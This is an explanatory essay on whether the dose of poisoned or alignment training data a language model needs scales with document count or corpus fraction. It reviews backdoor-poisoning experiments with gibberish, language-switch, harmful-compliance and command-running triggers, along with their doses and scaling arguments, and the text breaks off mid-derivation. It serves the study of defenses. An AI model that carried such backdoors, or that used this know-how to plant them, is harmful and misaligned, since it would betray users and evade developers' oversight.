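# Document counts or corpus fractions: how to measure a dose of training data

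## Counting a dose of training data

Training adjusts a large language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting how passages of text continue. Anyone who adds text to the training data can therefore change what the model later does. An attacker can plant web pages that teach it something harmful, and a developer can add documents that describe AI systems behaving well. Both need to know how much text is enough. They can state the dose as the number of documents added or as a fraction of all the training data.

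The choice between a document count and a corpus fraction matters most when people extrapolate from a small experiment to a model trained on a thousand times more text. A constant count then means the same few hundred documents, while a constant fraction means a thousand times as many. Within a single small experiment the choice hardly matters, because either number can be converted into the other. Research on data poisoning long assumed a constant fraction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption by showing that about 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. This result concerns a narrow kind of behaviour and leaves open whether facts, preferences or good conduct follow the same rule.

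### Tokens, steps and stages

A token is the unit of text that a model processes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. A document is whatever the developers collected as one item, such as a web page or a scientific paper. The corpus is all the text that a model trains on in a given stage, and its size is measured in tokens. Developers often have more text than they use, or use some of it more than once. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a pool of 9 trillion tokens and a training mix of about 6 trillion, and they note that a mix may repeat parts of its pool. A dose should be measured against the mix, because that is the text the model trains on.

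A model trains on many documents at a time. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) describes the usual training sequence as a packed window, which holds several short documents end to end or a slice from the middle of a long one. Many windows form a batch, and each training step changes the parameters once, based on the prediction error over the whole batch. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), pretraining took 100,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or about 210 billion tokens. An exposure is one instance of training on an inserted document, so a document that occurs sixteen times in the corpus gives sixteen exposures.

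Training comes in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved parameters) that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the stages used for its largest model. Pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Midtraining kept the same next-token objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant through reinforcement learning (the model acts, and training makes successful actions more likely) and supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates demonstrations). Researchers who cannot afford a full run often continue training someone else's checkpoint on next-token prediction, which is called continued pretraining.

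A fraction is hard to interpret without the training stage, because corpus sizes differ between stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added 5 billion tokens of synthetic text to a pretraining corpus of 500 billion and 0.5 billion to a midtraining corpus of 50 billion. The fraction was about 1% in both stages, but pretraining included ten times as many synthetic tokens.

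A Chinchilla-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that goes back to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. Many poisoning experiments follow the rule, but recent production models far exceed it. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in *K2-Horizon* both trained on 22 trillion tokens, which is over 3,000 tokens per parameter for the first and nearly 700 for the second.

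### Two kinds of thing to teach

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a specific cue, the trigger, is in the input. A poisoned document is one that somebody inserts to teach a model an unwanted behaviour, and clean data is the training text without that behaviour. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text everywhere else. For many backdoors, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears.

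A disposition, such as honesty under pressure, is a tendency that a model shows across many ordinary situations with no special cue. Tice and colleagues measured something of this kind with 4,174 short scenarios on topics such as deception and power seeking, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. To improve the scores, they added alignment documents, which describe AI systems behaving well and are usually synthetic.

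Poisoned documents and alignment documents differ in how much other text bears on the same situation. Suppose a trigger string occurs nowhere else on the internet. Then every training passage that contains it is poisoned, so the poison makes up 100% of the text in that context even if it is a tiny fraction of the corpus. Alignment documents make up only part of the text on their subject, because a web corpus already holds plenty of stories and arguments about how AI systems behave.

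### Converting one unit into the other

A single identity links the units:

count = fraction × corpus tokens ÷ tokens per document

The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12-billion-token corpus for their smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token corpus for their largest. Keeping the fraction at 0.0035% would have required about 5,400 documents for the largest model. A dose of 0.1% of the corpus, a figure from earlier poisoning work, equals about 7,100 documents of the same average length at 12 billion tokens, 155,000 at 260 billion and 13 million at 22 trillion.

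The last term of the identity, document length, is easy to overlook. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put 2,500 poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and give the fraction as 0.0005%. That works out at 500,000 tokens, or 200 per document. Their dose was ten times that of the 250-document study in documents, but nearly the same in tokens. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues fall in between, at roughly 740 tokens each. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the 250-document study, made a related point in its account of the work: an attacker with one guaranteed page in the training data could make the page longer. Document counts are therefore comparable across experiments only if the document lengths are given too.

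### The dose exponent

The rival hypotheses fit into one formula:

dose needed ∝ (corpus size)^α

Here the dose is a count of documents or of their tokens, and "needed" means needed to produce a fixed effect, such as a 50% attack success rate. The exponent α is the dose exponent. If α = 0, the dose needed doesn't depend on corpus size, so a constant count is enough. If α = 1, the dose has to grow in proportion to the corpus, so a constant fraction is enough. One can estimate α by finding the doses that produce the same effect at two corpus sizes, then dividing the logarithm of the ratio of doses by the logarithm of the ratio of corpus sizes.

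For values in between, the count rises with the corpus while the fraction falls. With α = 0.5, a corpus a hundred times larger needs ten times as many documents, at a tenth of the original fraction. If 250 documents are just enough at 12 billion tokens, larger corpora need roughly the following numbers.

| Corpus | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
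| 260 billion tokens | 250 | 340 | 1,160 | 5,400 |
| 22 trillion tokens | 250 | 530 | 10,700 | 458,000 |

An exponent of 0.5 would matter in practice, but one of 0.1 would matter little and is hard to tell from zero in any experiment academics can afford.

The value of α may depend on how long the effect of each inserted document lasts. Hu and colleagues used batches of 192 windows of 4,096 tokens, or about 786,000 tokens. A document of 1,680 tokens makes up 0.2% of such a batch, and if the batch size is fixed, this share is the same for any corpus size. But the gap between inserted documents grows with the corpus. If 250 documents are spread evenly over 12 billion tokens, the model trains on one about every 60 steps. Over 260 billion tokens, it trains on one about every 1,300 steps. If each exposure has a lasting effect, the length of the gap should not matter, and α should be near 0. If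 the clean steps in between gradually undo the effect, or train the model to do the opposite, then the amount of inserted text has to grow with the corpus and α moves towards 1.

The power law is a simplification. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. On their fit for one model, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 50% attack success from about 17 to about 20, which corresponds to an α of about 0.04 over that range. They caution that other formulas could fit the same points. The exponent can also be negative. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which extra clean data strengthens what a fixed set of examples teaches.

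### Why model size gets in the way

An experiment with only one corpus size cannot measure α. If the corpus always has 100 billion tokens, doubling the count also doubles the fraction, so a graph of success against count has the same shape as a graph of success against fraction. As Souly and colleagues point out, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose earlier work made 0.1% a standard figure, trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

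Such experiments can still show the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100-billion-token corpus, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then gave all three the same post-training. With their more effective trigger and document style, the attack succeeded on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The dose was the same in both document count and corpus fraction, so it evidently had a stronger effect on the larger models.

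An experiment that varies corpus size by scaling the corpus with the model, as the Chinchilla rule prescribes, can't separate the effects of the two. More clean data may dilute the inserted text, while a larger model may learn more from each example. Suppose the dose needed rises with corpus size to the power α and falls with model size to the power γ. Under the Chinchilla rule the corpus is always 20 times the parameter count, so the needed dose scales with corpus size to the power α − γ, and the experiment can measure only that difference. A constant dose could mean that neither factor matters, or that both exponents are 0.5 and cancel.

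The distinction matters for anyone who departs from the rule. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion tokens. Training the same model on 22 trillion tokens makes the corpus about 157 times larger but leaves the larger-model effect unchanged. The needed dose then stays the same if both exponents are 0 and rises about 12-fold if both are 0.5.

A smaller set of runs by Hu and colleagues shows how misleading the combined design can be. They put the same 50,000 documents into a 15-billion-token corpus for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a 40-billion-token corpus for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The fraction fell from about 0.07% to 0.025%, yet attack success after post-training rose from 0.6% to 20.8%. The larger model is the more likely explanation, though these were single runs, and in a related setting, changing only the random seed moved the 1.7-billion-parameter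 model's attack success between 0.3% and 9.4%. Treating the comparison as a test of corpus size alone would suggest that adding clean data makes the attack more effective.

The remedy for this confound is to vary the size of the corpus while keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues did this for their two smaller models, using half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on each of two corpora, of 100 and 500 billion tokens. All four models received the same 79.9 million tokens of inserted passages, biographies and test questions, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. For a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised a text less well when the corpus was larger. On the 500-billion-token corpus, it needed fewer copies to memorise a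 text than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

Wei and colleagues conclude that frequency relative to corpus size determines memorisation. The weakening shows only that α is above 0. It would equal 1 only if five times as many copies in the larger corpus restored exactly the same level of memorisation. The result is evidence against a constant count, though some backdoor experiments support one. *SilentCall* (2026) varied poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs and found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The value of α probably depends on what the inserted text is meant to teach.

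### Who gains from a constant count

For defenders against poisoning, α = 0 is the bad case, because growing corpora give attackers more places on the web to plant text, while the number of documents they need stays the same. If 250 surviving documents are enough to poison the 22-trillion-token corpus, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99% of the poison has to plant 25,000. If the attack instead required a constant fraction of 0.0035%, some 458,000 documents would have to survive the filter, and the attacker would have to plant 46 million. However, Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their text into a training set, more than the exact number of documents.

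A developer who wants to add alignment documents would benefit if α = 0. If the share had to stay at the 1% that Tice and colleagues used, a corpus of 22 trillion tokens would need 220 billion tokens of such text, or around 300 million documents. If the count matters instead, the original 5 billion pretraining tokens would still be enough, at about 0.02% of the corpus. But the developer can't assume that the exponent from the attacker's experiments applies. Those experiments mostly concern triggers that ordinary text never mentions, while the developer wants to change behaviour in situations that ordinary text describes all the time.

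## Backdoor experiments that hold the number of documents fixed

Until October 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually stated the dose as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the corpus, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They thought this realistic because an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the corpus for OLMo, a family of open models, through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that corpus, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site releases the copies that developers download.

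Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and then post-trained them into chat assistants. They tried four attacks at the 0.1% dose. Three still had an effect after post-training: a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, a backdoor that made it repeat its private instructions, and an attack without a trigger that biased it towards one product over another or towards a false fact. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not. For the gibberish attack, they also lowered the dose by factors of ten, down to 0.0001%. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest dose with a clear effect.

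On a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues later used contain 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two. The later result is therefore consistent with the earlier measurements, though the two teams measured success differently and at different stages, but it contradicts the way people extrapolated those measurements to larger corpora. If the requirement is 0.001% of the corpus, poisoning a corpus of 22 trillion tokens takes 220 million tokens, whereas if the requirement is a fixed count, poisoning it still takes about a million at most.

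*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) still gives its doses as percentages of tokens (0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%). Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, have a better reason to use a rate, because they measure how much worse a model predicts clean text as a larger share of its corpus is corrupted. In their runs, this general loss of quality follows a power law in the poison rate. It is a different outcome from planting one specific behaviour, so the natural unit of dose may well be different too.

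### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the size of the corpus. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

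| Parameters | Corpus | 250 documents as a fraction of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion tokens (half) | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

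The backdoor was the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can measure it on a raw pretrained model, whereas a backdoor for harmful compliance shows up only after the model has learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues could therefore check the attack at intervals throughout pretraining.

They measured it with perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a model. If a model assigns the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, each given the tokens before it, then

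perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 snippets of held-out text, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. Normal continuations had perplexities between about 10 and 50. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded, and the team counted that as a successful attack.

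With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at all four sizes, and every increase at the end of training was above 200. In Anthropic's published charts, the 600-million-parameter model finished at about 240 and the larger ones mostly between 400 and 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

The timing is more informative than the final values. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so one can read each training curve as a dose-response curve. Halfway through the 250-document runs, every model had trained on about 125 poisoned documents, mixed with 6 billion clean tokens for the smallest model and 130 billion for the largest.

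In the 250-document runs, perplexity after the trigger began to rise after roughly 110 documents (45% of training) for the 2-billion-parameter model, 145 (55% to 60%) for the two largest models and 190 (75%) for the smallest, so 250 documents left the smallest model little margin. In the 500-document runs, perplexity began to rise after 100 to 125 documents in all four models, then climbed similarly across them. The threshold for this backdoor thus seems to lie between 100 and 200 documents, and the 100-document runs ended too early to reach it.

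### Why the half and double runs matter most

The four Chinchilla-optimal runs can measure only the difference α − γ, which is close to zero. If the 250-document curves are taken at face value, the threshold falls from about 190 exposures to about 145 while the corpus grows 22-fold, which gives a net exponent of about −0.1. The 500-document curves show no trend. But a difference near zero could also come from two large effects that cancel.

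The runs on the half-size and double-size corpora rule out most of that possibility, because they hold the model fixed while the corpus size varies fourfold. If the required dose were a constant fraction, a model that needed 150 poisoned documents on the half-size corpus would need 600 on the double-size one, so even the runs with 500 would have failed. On all three corpora, perplexity rose after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents for the 600-million-parameter model and about 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model.

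These ranges are wide, though. A threshold that rose from 150 documents on the smallest corpus to 250 on the largest would mean an α of about 0.37, and the charts are too coarse to exclude a drift of that kind. An α of 0.2 would raise the threshold by only a third over a fourfold range, an increase that three noisy runs per setting could easily miss. Between 24 billion and 22 trillion tokens, it would multiply the required dose by nearly four. Even then the attacker would need only around a thousand documents, so the practical warning still holds. The runs clearly exclude a threshold that is a constant fraction of the corpus.

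They also cover only the two smaller models, and the most heavily trained of these was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than recent production models. Nobody has yet published a version of this experiment in which a small model trains on trillions of tokens that include the same 250 documents.

If α is near zero, then γ must be near zero too, at least for gibberish backdoors. Other backdoors become easier to plant as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) concerns adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a fixed model. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% on one with 1.5 billion. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be more vulnerable, which may offset a small dilution by clean data. I suspect gibberish is so easy to learn that extra capacity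 hardly helps.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) propose a theoretical mechanism for the near-constant count, based on how networks learn new features.

### Changing the mixture on one model

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version with poison added. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This tested whether the result extends beyond gibberish, which is a collapse of the model's output, to a specific and coherent change in behaviour.

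The team started from the checkpoint halfway through Pythia's training. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). Attack success was similar across runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though runs with a low poison rate had processed far more clean text by that point.

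Souly and colleagues give the length of this experiment as 100 steps in their methods and 300 in their results. They also give the range of poison rates as 0.1% to 5%, but the batch settings they list imply 2% to 50% of training sequences. These discrepancies do not undermine the comparison between runs, but they make it hard to state the exact range over which the count held constant. The runs were also short, and the model had little time to forget because a poisoned batch came at least every fifth step. In the 13-billion-parameter run, by contrast, many clean steps separated one poisoned document from the next.

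The density of poison within a batch did matter. When it was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive parameter updates on poisoned data. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 sequences, so if a behaviour took ten updates to learn, batches with 10% poison would use about 1,000 poisoned examples and batches with 50% poison about 5,000. This would make little difference to a real attack, in which a few hundred documents scattered over billions of tokens would nearly all fall into separate batches, making the number of poisoned updates almost equal to the number of poisoned documents.

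Souly and colleagues also tested whether a model that has already trained on more clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, or about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens, and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of poison. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, normally falls during training, so they used the same low value for all three checkpoints to keep it from confounding the comparison. Every checkpoint reached a high attack success rate after about four batches. The number of batches needed was similar with Pythia's original learning rates, though the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

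This is good evidence that earlier clean training doesn't protect a model against this backdoor. It can't show what happens when clean text comes between or after the poisoned examples, and later clean training does weaken the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the team could vary the amount of clean data with much less compute. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the team ran each setting five times. When the poisoned examples were shuffled in at random, attack success depended almost entirely on how many there were, and a hundredfold increase in dataset size barely changed the success rate.

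For every poisoned example in those datasets, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data. They enlarged the dataset by adding only harmless data, so the number of refusals stayed equal to the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated text doesn't dilute the backdoor, but it didn't test how a hundred times more refusals would affect it.

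They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with both the harmful-compliance backdoor and the switch to German. For the switch to German, attack success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They ran most settings at the largest size only once. Harmful compliance took more poisoned examples than on Llama, and they could not tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

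The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A count from one experiment therefore applies to another only if the training settings are comparable.

The order of the training data also mattered. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not. Fewer were needed after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000, so more clean data made the backdoor harder to plant, unlike in the shuffled runs and at the Pythia checkpoints. The team has no good explanation for this.

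### How far to trust the fitted formulas

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues looked for formulas that predict attack success from the number of poisoned examples, β, and the size of the dataset, n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of basic operations and keeps simple ones that fit the data. It produced these three:

- Llama fine-tuning: success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)
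- GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning: success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)
- Pythia pretraining: success = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

To find the dose for a target success rate s on Llama, take logarithms and solve for β:

β = [log log n − log log(0.86/s)] ÷ log(1/0.86)

Only the first term depends on the dataset, so the required number grows extremely slowly, as log log n. Squaring the dataset size doubles log n and adds a fixed 4.6 examples. By this formula, going from 100,000 examples to 10 billion would raise the number needed for 50% success from about 20 to about 25. A power law through the formula's values at 1,000 and 100,000 examples would give about 32. The data can't distinguish the two, but a difference of about seven examples hardly matters at this scale.

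The formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on the dataset size n, but it underestimates that number. It implies that 80% success takes about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in one of 100,000, but in the team's own experiments it took between 50 and 90.

The Pythia formula does not include n, which matches the checkpoint results. Its β makes sense only as a number of fully poisoned batches, although the appendix defines it as a number of examples. The formula then gives success rates of 14%, 48%, 76% and 90% after one, two, three and four batches. If β counted examples, four poisoned sequences would be enough for a 90% success rate, which the rest of the work contradicts.

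Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the operations the program may use, can lead to different equations. The fits are a fair summary of how little dataset size mattered within the tested range, but a poor basis for predicting a dose outside it.

### The constant differs between behaviours

The number of documents a backdoor needs can stay the same as the corpus grows and still be large. The figure of 250 documents applies to one backdoor under one set of training conditions, and other backdoors needed very different numbers. The last row of this table comes from Hu and colleagues, who tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command. The other rows come from Souly and colleagues.

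| Backdoor | Training | Dose and result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining from scratch | 100 documents failed, 250 succeeded |
| Switch to German | Pythia, fully poisoned batches | About 4 batches, or 4,096 sequences, for high success |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples for 80% success |
| Harmful compliance | Llama fine-tuning | About 17 to 20 examples for 50% success, by the fitted formula |
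| Running a command | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 250 documents gave 0%, 50,000 gave 0.6% to 21% |

The two rows on switching to German show how much the conditions matter. Pythia needed over 4,000 examples but only four updates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned one example at a time, needed 50 to 90 examples and the same number of updates. Neither count can be applied from one setting to the other. Packing the poison into full batches probably inflated Pythia's example count, because denser batches needed more examples.

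Hu and colleagues tested 250 documents at all three of their model sizes, and the attack never succeeded after post-training. Even with 2,500 of their short documents, which roughly match the gibberish experiment in tokens, success after post-training ranged from only 0% to 1.4%. These were single runs. Souly and colleagues did not measure success after post-training in their main experiment, so part of the gap between the two results may reflect what post-training removed. Similarly, the harmful-compliance backdoor of Zhang and colleagues had no measurable effect on safety after post-training, even at 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times the dose that was enough for gibberish.

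In a summary dated 9 October 2025, Souly and colleagues say their result holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". But in their fuller accounts they caution that they explored a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviours may need more data. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training.

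The effect of at least one kind of poisoning depends on the percentage instead. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and counted how often it made the specific mentions the poison was meant to teach. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which were 40% poison. The range of counts is narrow and the dose is far higher than in any pretraining attack, but the result is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

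## Why opposing data decides which unit matters

The gibberish backdoor took about the same number of documents in every corpus, while the effect in *Phantom Transfer* followed the percentage. The amount of opposing data, meaning clean data that teaches the model to do something different in the same situation, could explain both results. A trigger string that nobody else uses has no opposing data, however large the corpus, but a preference between two brands has some, and the amount grows with the corpus.

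Two short derivations make this precise. One finds the behaviour the model would settle into if training ran indefinitely, and the other finds how quickly the model approaches it.

### Where training would settle

Next-token training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It helps to group the training data by context, meaning the text before the token to be predicted, as *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) does. Let π(c) be how often context c occurs, p_c the distribution of tokens that follow it in the corpus, and q_c the model's prediction. Then

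loss = Σ_c π(c) × [H(p_c) + KL(p_c ‖ q_c)]

The entropy H(p_c) is the uncertainty in the data, which no model can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the mismatch between data and prediction, and is zero only when the two are equal. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) uses the same identity for whole sequences to show that a model reaches the lowest possible loss by predicting the true probabilities. Here each context has its own term, so a model flexible enough to treat contexts separately minimizes its loss by setting q_c = p_c in each one.

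Corpus size enters the loss only through π(c). A rare context contributes little to the loss, so training adjusts the model's predictions there less often, but the best prediction stays the same. That prediction depends on what share of the training passages relevant to that kind of situation show the inserted behaviour. If clean text never contains the trigger, that share is 100% whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 22 trillion.

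A contested behaviour is different. Suppose a developer inserts N documents that show it, and a fraction m of the D clean documents deal with the same situation but show something else. Then

share = N ÷ (N + mD)

Let m be 1 in 1,000 and N be 2,500. With 10 million clean documents, 10,000 of them oppose the behaviour and its share is 20%. With 100 million, the share drops to 2.4%. Getting back to 20% takes 25,000 inserted documents, which is the same 0.025% of the corpus as before. For any target share s,

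N = mD × s ÷ (1 − s)

The dose needed is proportional to D, so α = 1.

Between these two cases lie behaviours that clean text mentions very rarely. The table gives the share for 2,500 inserted documents.

| Clean documents | m = 0 | m = 1 in 1,000,000 | m = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 99.6% | 20% |
| 100 million | 100% | 96% | 2.4% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 71% | 0.25% |
| 10 billion | 100% | 20% | 0.025% |

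With m at one in a million, growing the corpus tenfold from 10 million documents has almost no effect, so an experimenter would reasonably conclude that the count is what matters. But at 10 billion documents, the same behaviour is heavily contested. The change comes when opposing documents become as numerous as inserted ones, at D = N/m, or 2.5 billion documents in this example. A constant count measured on small corpora is therefore safe to extrapolate to a larger corpus only if that corpus contains few opposing documents.

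### Whether trained models match the shares

On average, pretrained models come close to the probabilities in their data. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares a model's actual surprise at real text with the surprise its own predictions imply. The actual surprise was zero to four percent higher, whether the model had sixteen tokens of context or a hundred kilobytes. This average could still hide large errors in rare contexts.

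A more direct test gives a model contradictory answers to the same question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If a model reproduces frequencies, the correct solution should get 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. Most of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

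*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on facts that came in two conflicting versions. In every model, each version received between 49% and 51% of their combined probability. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave them probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The share rule predicts this result if both versions were equally common in training.

The match is not exact. When the errors in Krestnikov's data were random instead of following a rule, the largest of the four models gave the correct solution 59% of the time. With a different false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, it was correct 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. These departures are modest, but both answers were equally common in these cases, so they provide little evidence about a behaviour with a share of 2%.

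Minority behaviours might appear less often in a model's output than in its training data. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical analysis of transformers that recommend products, finds that small differences in frequency can give whatever is already popular disproportionate exposure. The way a model produces text can have a similar effect. A behaviour with a predicted probability of 20% appears in a fifth of the answers if developers sample from the probabilities, but never appears if they always take the most likely option and the alternative has 80%.

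Neither effect would change the exponent. If the model's behaviour depends only on the share, however steeply, then keeping the behaviour fixed means keeping the share fixed, so N still has to grow with mD. Amplifying the majority multiplies the number of documents needed by the same factor at every corpus size.

It is harder to decide what counts as the same context. In the derivation, a context is an exact sequence of tokens, and nearly every long sequence occurs only once. A real model generalises between similar passages, so m depends on which passages the model treats as alike, and nobody can determine that from the corpus. Models do seem to distinguish sharply between a trigger and similar strings. When Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching and harmful-compliance backdoors with strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. Clean text with similar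 strings may therefore offer little opposition to a backdoor.

Their Llama experiment used one untriggered refusal per poisoned example, so compliance made up 100% of responses to requests with the trigger and 50% of responses to all harmful requests. Adding harmless data changed neither share, so the share rule predicts the flat result they found, wherever the boundary lies. With a hundred refusals per poisoned example, compliance would make up only about 1% of responses to all harmful requests, and the backdoor would depend on how well the model separates requests with the trigger from those without.

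### How quickly the inserted text takes hold

The share rule is incomplete because it doesn't account for how quickly a model learns. By that rule alone, one document with a unique trigger would be enough to plant a backdoor, since it makes up 100% of the documents containing that trigger. But 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) shows part of the reason. When only some tokens ever follow a context, the best prediction gives the others a probability of exactly zero, which training can approach but finite model outputs can't reach. As an invented example, suppose a model starts with odds of one in a million for the behaviour after the trigger, and each exposure multiplies those odds by 1.1. The odds become even after about 145 exposures. A threshold can therefore arise that doesn't depend on corpus size, provided the clean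 steps between exposures don't undo the progress.

Whether they undo it depends on how strongly clean data resists the change. The following model is the author's own illustration, built from standard parts, and not a published result about poisoning. Reduce the network to a single adjustable quantity x, the displacement from the value that clean data alone would produce. Clean data pulls x back towards zero with a force hx, where h is the curvature of the clean loss, or how steeply that loss rises as x moves away from its best value. Inserted data makes up a fraction ε of training and pulls x outwards with a constant force g. With learning rate η, each step changes x by

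Δx = η × (εg − hx)

Starting from zero, the displacement after T steps is approximately

x(T) = (εg/h) × (1 − e^(−ηhT))

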